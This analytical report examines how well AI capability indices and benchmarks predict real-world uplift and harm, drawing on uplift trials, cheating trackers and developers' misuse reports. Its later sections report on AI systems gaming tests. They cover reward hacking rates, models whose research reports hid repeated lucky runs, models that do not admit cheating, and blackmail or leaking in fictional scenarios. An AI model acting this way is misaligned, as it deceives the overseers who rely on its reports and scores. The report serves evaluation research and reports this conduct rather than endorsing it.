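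Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. A critic can reply that the spacing comes from the S-curve Epoch chose, and that nobody has shown that the steps are equal.

On any one benchmark, the curve treats improvements from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% as equal. We have no independent measure of ability to check whether they are. Depending on the benchmark, the last few questions might require a real breakthrough or just be badly worded. A straight line would count the improvement from 88% to 95% as less than a third of the improvement from 50% to 73%.

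The researchers tried almost exactly this, refitting the data with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. They present this as a robustness check, and it is reassuring about the order of the models, because any curve that rises with ability will put them in much the same order. But the result supports the critics on spacing, because two curves that imply different distances between models fit the evidence about equally well.

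Epoch describes the scale as linear, but it says that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to index points. Its example is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. When the index was launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. This is a fair answer to anyone who reads the index as a measure of usefulness or danger, but the claim that equal steps on the index represent equal steps in ability remains unsupported.

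The dispute affects how we should interpret an apparent acceleration in 2024. The paper found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that. Models trained to reason at length appeared later that year, which makes a real acceleration plausible. But many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also appeared around then, and they separate recent models more sharply than older benchmarks did. Steady progress can look faster when the tests become more sensitive to it. The slope in the equation is meant to correct for this, but it does so fully only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape.

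METR's time horizon also started to grow faster in 2024, doubling about every four months instead of every seven. However, METR's longer tasks may separate models more sharply than its short ones do, so the time horizon and the combined score may be distorted in the same way. Their agreement is evidence of a real acceleration, but weaker evidence than two independent measurements would give.

### One ability or several

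A model with a higher index can do worse on some benchmarks, even though the equation gives each model a single ability and so predicts that it will do better on all of them. In Epoch's launch data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) had an index of 133.6 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 132.3, but on the mock mathematics competition Claude scored 9% and Gemini 23%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports similar exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

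The researchers call the single number an oversimplification but defend it because it works well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, ability, difficulty and slope together explained 81% of the variation on average. That is a good result for such a simple method of ranking language models against one another. The fit is good partly because language models are similar, since developers train them in much the same way on much the same text.

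The method fails when it is applied to people as well as language models, because the two differ too much. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse. The equation predicts that whichever has the higher ability, the person or the model, will do better on both tests, so a single number cannot describe a person who beats a model on one test and loses to it on the other.

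For this reason, researchers outside Epoch built a Bayesian version in 2026 with four abilities: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent on long tasks, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. Each benchmark draws on the four in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. By the late summer of 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were roughly level with skilled generalists on agent tasks and still behind experts on abstract reasoning. The four-ability version was also much better than a single-ability version at predicting scores that the researchers had held back.

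But the extra detail depended on extra assumptions. Only 6% of the possible results existed, and at first different runs of the calculation settled on different sets of abilities. The set became stable only after adding the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last, though the data could outweigh this second assumption. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. The second assumption is awkward for access decisions because a new model with few results would get a higher estimate partly for being new, when the reason for testing it was to find out whether it had improved.

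Epoch has responded by publishing separate indices for particular fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the versions for mathematics and software engineering keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, but re-estimate each model's ability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general score suggests. Because Epoch scales every field to advance at the same pace as the general index, these versions cannot show whether mathematics or programming is improving faster over the long run.

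### What the component benchmarks measure

What a combined score measures also depends on whether its benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks for this kind of problem in *Measuring what matters* (2025). More recent studies look for it statistically, by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, and set aside eight that no longer separated models or gave unreliable rankings. If the groups are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order (convergence), and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark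 (discrimination).

Capability benchmarks passed the test of convergence but mostly failed the test of discrimination. Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated with scores on knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as they did with each other. This helps explain why a single index works as well as it does, but it also means that a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence about reasoning in particular. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before making these comparisons, which may therefore hide narrower differences between the skills.

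By contrast, safety benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and avoiding bias often disagreed with others of the same kind. The correlation between two such benchmarks' rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues point out that "bias" may cover several different things, so the disagreement does not prove that the tests are bad. But a developer could look safe or unsafe depending on which test it chose to report.

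They also found benchmarks that seemed to measure something other than their stated subject. BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two gym-goers is strong when the text does not say. A model can answer wrongly because it relies on a stereotype or reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

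The way a test is marked also affected the rankings. Benchmarks that used the same marking format, such as multiple choice or marking by another language model, tended to agree. In a statistical comparison, shared format predicted agreement more strongly than shared subject did (0.275 against 0.138 on the same scale). Some of the apparent ability in a combined score may therefore be skill at a particular kind of test. The study covered only single-exchange tests that a computer could mark, so we do not know whether the same is true of long tasks in which a model uses tools.

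For a July 2026 audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and compared the results with scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. One of the four, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and say whether they were safe. How closely its results tracked capability depended on the scoring method. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, while the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16.

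R-Judge's headline measure, F1, had a worse flaw in that it gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Because 52.7% of the records were unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out, had the strongest link with a separate measure of safety. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, it correlated at 0.72 with how well models resisted jailbreaks. This is useful evidence that the two tests measure something in common, but some agreement was expected because both test whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm also counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tries and fails. A model can therefore get a good safety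 score because it is incompetent, and a more competent successor may score worse.

Models with higher knowledge scores tended to complete more ordinary customer-service tasks when acting as agents (a correlation of 0.60). Among the first 21 models, however, those with higher knowledge scores were also more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour). With 40 models, this correlation weakened to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm disappeared when the sample grew from seven models to 18. Correlations from a handful of models are a poor basis for policy, and even the larger samples here are small.

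Averages make these flaws hard to find. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish the result for every question, because only these results can show whether a rise in the average came from better ability, leaked answers or faulty questions. Epoch mostly works with averages, since many benchmarks release nothing else. Its index therefore takes few resources to produce, but it inherits faults that nobody can see in the averages.

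### METR's time horizon and Artificial Analysis's indices

METR's time horizon expresses capability as a length of time, which makes it easy to understand. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. The mathematics is almost the same as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. Across the models that have both measures, the Epoch index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The two capability scores largely agree, but this is not evidence that either predicts what happens after release.

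METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, but equal differences in minutes may not be equal differences in capability. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. If capability is proportional to the number of doublings, the update was an advance of about 1.3 doublings. The second interpretation is easier to believe, but METR's data are consistent with both. METR's tasks also cover a much narrower range than Epoch's, so the time horizon is better evidence about software work than about general ability.

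The testing company Artificial Analysis chooses the weights for its combined scores itself. It also runs every benchmark itself, so developers cannot improve their position by withholding results. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, each of which weights capabilities by how often they come up in real work in that field. This weighting suits a law firm choosing a product better than a general index does. It is less suitable for judging danger, because an ability that people rarely need, such as growing a virus, would get almost no weight however much damage it could do.

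### Ranking, trend and a reason to look closer

A combined index is good for ranking models that are far apart, but less useful near the top. When the researchers wrote their paper, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress, and small changes in the data could reorder them.

It also supports a broad claim about the rate of progress. The central estimate is an improvement of 0.55 units a year. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the estimate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95 cases. Forecasting from the trend is riskier. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were about to arrive.

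A sudden rise in the index is a good reason to look more closely. In simulations, the researchers could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations where there was none. That error rate is tolerable for screening, the use the researchers recommend, but too high for deciding to withdraw a product.

A low index score does not rule out a dangerous skill. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch built a separate one for cybersecurity. A model designed to find software flaws could therefore have a modest general score and still be excellent at hacking.

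No one can convert index points into an amount of harm or benefit, because the equation has no term for users, safeguards or defences. If a new model scores ten points higher than its predecessor, an official could reasonably order tests of specific dangerous skills before release, but could not conclude from the score that attacks will become ten per cent more likely.

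## Experiments that compare scores with what people and systems achieve

Researchers have to observe people or systems doing the work to find out what a capability score means in practice. The strongest way to do this before a release is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without an AI system. Random assignment should make the groups alike in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the system. A benchmark doesn't compare people with and without the system, so a model may answer 90% of virology questions correctly and still not help someone who could have found the answers with a search engine, or who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

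Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people with their usual tools, the AI system alone, and people using the system. They define the uplift ratio as the result of people with the system divided by the result of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means the system added nothing. Testing the system alone shows how much of its ability is lost when people use it. If people succeed 40% of the time, the system 90%, and people with the system 44%, the uplift ratio is only 1.1, even though the system's own score was accurate.

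Trials are also limited because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer stand-in tasks. Volunteers are rarely as motivated as an attacker, the work lasts only hours or weeks, and new models appear while the study is running. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that research on people working with AI mostly measures the average improvement for typical users, whereas a safety decision depends on how much a determined person could gain.

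### Medical decisions

In a trial by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, and some participants had help from one of three language models. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024, since updated) summarises the results. The models did well on their own, but people using them were no better than the control group at choosing appropriate care and worse at identifying the relevant medical conditions. Users and models gave each other incomplete information, and users had trouble making use of the models' suggestions.

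Medical training does not necessarily solve this. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed no better with a language model than with conventional resources, although the model performed strongly on its own. A trial this small could have missed a modest benefit.

A newer study did find a benefit. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each completed 16 cases. The researchers did not warn them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. The model had correctly answered 86.4% of the questions eligible for the study.

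The same model score can lead to quite different results. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, a model is right 86% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The doctor is wrong and the model right in about 26% of cases (0.30 × 0.86), while the doctor is right and the model wrong in about 10% (0.70 × 0.14). A doctor who switches to the model's answer in half of each group gains about 8 percentage points of accuracy. A doctor who switches in only a fifth of the cases where the model is right, but half of those where it is wrong, gains almost nothing. The model's score affects both results, but predicting either one also requires knowing how the doctor responds to advice.

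### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether high biology scores mean that a model can help a beginner do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose these models for their results on biology benchmarks, and the models' safety classifiers were off. Participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

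Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main measure. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding dropouts weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

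Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 stages of work that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. So the models probably helped a little, mostly with getting started, but far less than one would expect from their benchmark results.

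This was partly because the models often gave wrong details on the harder tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

How reassuring this is depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a safety trial should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The trial's results suggest that a fivefold increase is unlikely for these models and users, but they cannot rule out a doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

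Bengio and colleagues report that several developers had already added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. Those tests may well have overstated what a beginner could do with a model that summer, but the trial's results are too uncertain to show that adding the safeguards was a mistake.

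The participants also had to work alone, with messaging blocked and no teacher. An attacker might work for a year or recruit an experienced technician. The technician could make the AI matter more or less, because a skilled person needs less help but is better at spotting wrong advice. Computer-based studies are quicker to run, but they would not settle this because they leave out the manual work that participants in the laboratory found difficult. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, measured beginners on written questions and coding tasks, including benchmarks that developers use to score models.

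The models in the laboratory trial are also well out of date. The Remote Labor Index, run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects to an acceptable standard. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% to about 20% in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A small effect in mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about late-2026 models.

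### Programmers who will not work without AI

METR found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish tasks with the AI tools of early 2025. It began a new trial with newer tools that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new data as unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of the work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the trial will underestimate the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

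METR has since tried a design without an AI-free group. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

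This is one task in a pilot study, and it does not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. But when deciding whether to release a new model, comparing it with an older one is often more useful, because people already have the older model and the comparison measures what the release would add.

### Research problems the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to make a discovery that people had made too recently for the models to have read about it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had to beat a strong existing method of further training a language model by inventing a new one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

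On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from breaking the task's rules. After the researchers corrected for both, the share fell to 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method made no real improvement.

Both models' reports suggested that they had done better. The models had repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. If chance alone typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. An official who relied on these reports would have thought AI research was much closer to being automated than the experiment showed.

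Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, rebuilt part of the method but did not match the original result. Part of the difficulty was therefore in carrying out the idea, not just in coming up with it.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because Epoch chose a human project that had succeeded, while many of researchers' ideas fail. Nobody gave a human team the same starting point and 3,000 hours, either. The 15% figure compares Sol with one good result, so it does not mean that Sol is 15% as capable as a human researcher.

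*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both pieces of work.

Epoch also gave six models real tasks from its own office work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch publishes.

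### Whether more capable models cheat less

An access decision also depends on how a system behaves when nobody checks each step. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking, or passing a check without doing the task properly. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

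The models' capability ranking differs from their ranking by cheating rate. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 at its highest setting first for capability, Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Astra cheated least, and Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tie when Fable 5.2 runs at a slightly lower setting. Such a small difference in capability can hardly explain why Fable's cheating rate was five times Astra's.

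The worst results came from other models, including Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, so the companies' training methods may explain the differences in cheating better than capability does. The order also changed when Gray Swan tested the models against malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted these best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

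Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls their conclusions. It has also developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. This is a possible conflict of interest, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Nvidia's models did badly on the tests for both cheating and hidden instructions.

Other testers found different cheating rates. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, whereas Gray Swan measured 4.1% for the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in hacking exercises and ran each of five models 475 times. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, so they show no clear trend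 across releases. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back because of its hacking skill, had the lowest rate of the five.

A low cheating rate is also only one part of good conduct. Mowshowitz considers Astra badly aligned with what users want and reports that most users' feedback on it has been negative. User feedback is less systematic than a test, but it covers ordinary requests that 25 scenarios may miss.

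Cheating can also distort the capability score itself. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than it had in any other public model with the same test software. The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
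| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

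Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable check, because UK AISI found that they did not consistently admit it and described cheating as wrong less than half the time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should examine the full record of what an agent did. Those records can also show that a score is too low. On a test of airline customer service, faulty and ambiguous tasks led scores to understate by nearly half the agents' ability to solve a problem reliably on repeated attempts.

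### Where scores carry over

Capability scores plausibly carry over to useful work. In Remote Labor Index results republished by Human Progress, agents built on newer models completed more freelance projects to the standard of a paid professional. Opus 4.6 had led with 4.17% of projects, but Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Fable 5 reached 16.1%. Human judges compared the work with what a professional had delivered, so the results are much closer to a commercial outcome than a multiple-choice test score is. Some of the improvement came from better supporting software rather than from the models themselves.

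METR's pilot supports the same conclusion, since people got more done with the newer model. Together with Epoch's results on office tasks, this suggests that capability is more useful for predicting which of two models will get more done than for predicting whether either is good enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar problem with absolute scores in programming, where software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass a well-known benchmark. However, all of these results concern legitimate work, and an attacker may need only one success in many attempts.

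Some researchers design evaluations specifically to predict performance. In 2025 Zhou and colleagues proposed general scales for rating how much reasoning, specialist knowledge and other abilities a question demands. They measure how a model performs at each level of demand, then use that profile to predict whether it will answer a new question correctly. The profile is more informative than an average score because it can identify which questions a strong model will get wrong. But further evidence is needed to predict what happens when people act on the model's answers.

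*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) presents the ProofAgent Index, which combines an agent's test behaviour with the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the owner's ability to monitor and control it. In simulated healthcare and finance work, the index helped predict which configurations would fail on tests that were not part of it. More capable models behaved better, but capability alone did not determine whether an agent was ready. The results are encouraging, but they come from simulations rather than real deployments. They are also not independent, because Bousetouane works for the company behind the index and the same company's software supplied the unseen tests.

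### Turning an index into a forecast

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a method that could make existing scores predictive. Researchers would run uplift trials on several models, then estimate how uplift changes with benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. Once researchers had estimated these values, they could forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when a forecast was worrying.

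The main obstacle is the number of trials needed. A formula with five benchmarks has at least five values to estimate, so it needs results from many more than five models to be trustworthy. The laboratory trial provides only one result, because participants could switch freely between three companies' models. A single combined index would need far fewer trials, although it hides differences between abilities.

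METR's design could provide the necessary data if researchers extended it to more models. They could give the same task to people using models with a wide range of scores, and keep a comparison group without AI for as long as people will agree to join it. Before each new model's trial, they would publish a forecast of its uplift with a margin of error. A record of accurate forecasts would show that the index predicts uplift on that task. Researchers would need to keep checking this, because each new frontier model is likely to score above the range used to build the forecasting formula.

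The safe stand-in task also has to predict performance on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it should first explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks that researchers can safely run. That is a low threshold for a decision about weapons, because nearly three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Even a good forecast of uplift covers only how much more an attacker could do, so forecasting harm would still require records of real attacks.

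## Records of what followed release, and expert estimates of harm

AI developers publish reports on people who tried to misuse their models. They also use capability scores to decide who can use a model, so the scores affect what misuse there is to report. This makes it hard to tell, by comparing the scores with the reports, whether higher-scoring models did more harm.

### How restriction can make an accurate warning look false

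Suppose a developer has two models, one with a high capability score and one with a low score. If either were open to everyone, 2,000 people would try to use it to attack someone. Of these, 10% would succeed with the high-scoring model and 1% with the low-scoring one, so the score is an accurate warning. The developer therefore gives the high-scoring model only to vetted organisations, where five people misuse it, and releases the other to everyone.

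| | High-scoring model | Low-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks if anyone could use it | 200 | 20 |
| Attempts after the access decision | 5 | 2,000 |
| Expected successful attacks on record | 0.5 | 20 |

An analyst who compared scores with attacks would conclude that high-scoring models are safer. Comparing the success rate per attempt would be fairer, but with only five attempts there is a 59% chance that none succeeds, and the analyst would then see no sign of danger.

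If the high-scoring model were useless to attackers, the restricted release would also be followed by no attacks, so the record would look much the same as if the restriction had prevented them. A year without attacks is therefore not enough to tell whether the developer was right to restrict the model or critics were right that the warning was exaggerated.

Safeguards cause a similar problem. If the developer released the high-scoring model to everyone with filters that stopped 95% of attempts, about 100 people would get through and ten would succeed, half as many as with the low-scoring model. The record would reflect the combined effect of the model and its filters, so it would be a poor guide to what would happen if the developer published the weights.

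Developers also miss some misuse. They can monitor their own services, but not copies of a model that people run on their own computers. The most skilled attackers are probably also the best at hiding, so the cases developers find may be clumsier than the ones they miss. The most serious harms are also rare. A model that adds a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe each year will probably be replaced before one happens, so its record won't show the risk.

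One way around these problems is to compare models with similar scores but different access rules. If a freely downloadable model later matches a restricted model's score, the record of what follows its release will show what people do with that level of ability. But defenders may by then have used the restricted model to fix their software, in which case the record would understate the harm that an earlier open release would have done.

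### Mythos Preview's cybersecurity index and the public evidence

After Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence on the dispute.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity version of its index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some earlier comparisons had used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, and some had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The quiet launch of GPT-5.5 is therefore weaker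 evidence about Mythos Preview than the sceptics thought, but the intervals overlap, so the gap between the models may be modest.

The index mostly measures exploit development, the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack, but the most striking public evidence is about finding flaws. Epoch counted the flaws rated High or Critical at 21 notable organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to the model. In April 2026, when the programme began, the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above that level.

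Spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time, which may explain part of the new model's apparently large effect. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and OpenAI funded a similar programme. An organisation that searches its code far more thoroughly will find more flaws even with an older model. The security startup AISLE says that small, publicly downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this result doesn't prove that older models would have found as many.

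The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had already run several AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The earlier searches had been thorough, which makes this a useful check but also means there may have been little left to find. Other organisations were more impressed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

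Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploit development. It thinks the model's advantage over earlier ones in finding flaws lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Someone would have to run Mythos Preview and an older model over the same code with the same budget to find out how much of the rise came from the model.

None of this evidence shows whether the index can predict attacks. The organisations with access were defenders, so the public record mainly shows a benefit. Epoch expects that if such capabilities were widely available, successful attacks would increase greatly unless defenders fixed flaws much faster. That judgement is reasonable, but the restricted release could not test it.

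### What developers' misuse reports add

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, the report finds that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. If so, more people can now carry out a serious attack, and a forecast of harm based on past attackers would be too low.

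But Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. According to the broadcaster WDBO, the company described them as the most notable and novel activity it has identified and said they "aren't typical misuse". Cases chosen this way can show that a kind of misuse is possible, but not how common it is.

An earlier Anthropic analysis covered a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) did, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate the AI's work across an attack rather than by their technical skill. A model's capability score does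 not measure how well its users coordinate that work.

The number of banned accounts is hard to interpret as a measure of harm. It depends on how many people used the models and how thoroughly Anthropic looked for misuse, and someone who writes malware may never use it to break into anything. Anthropic also improved its detection systems in response to the analysis, so if it bans more accounts next year, the cause may be better detection rather than more misuse.

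OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some use different models at different stages. Each developer may therefore see only part of an operation, and nobody can link the resulting harm to one model's score.

These reports would be more useful for testing scores if developers published, for each model, the number of users, the number of attempts at misuse, and the share of those attempts that safeguards stopped. Developers could also estimate how much misuse they miss by having people check a random sample of accounts. If the checkers found 20 misusers and the automated system had flagged only five of them, the system would be catching about a quarter. Misuse is rare, so the sample would have to be large, and checking it would intrude on users' privacy because people would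 be reading their conversations.

### CVSS and EPSS in software security

Software security has much better records. Every year researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws, far more than companies can fix promptly, so defenders must choose which to fix first. For years they have relied on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage a successful attack could do. Like a capability index, it reflects what could happen but not how likely it is.

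The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) tested its third version by scoring every flaw published as of 1 December 2022 and observing which ones attackers tried to exploit that month.

| Rule for choosing flaws | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of exploited flaws caught |
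|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| EPSS, set to choose as many as CVSS 9.1 | about 15% | 90.4% |

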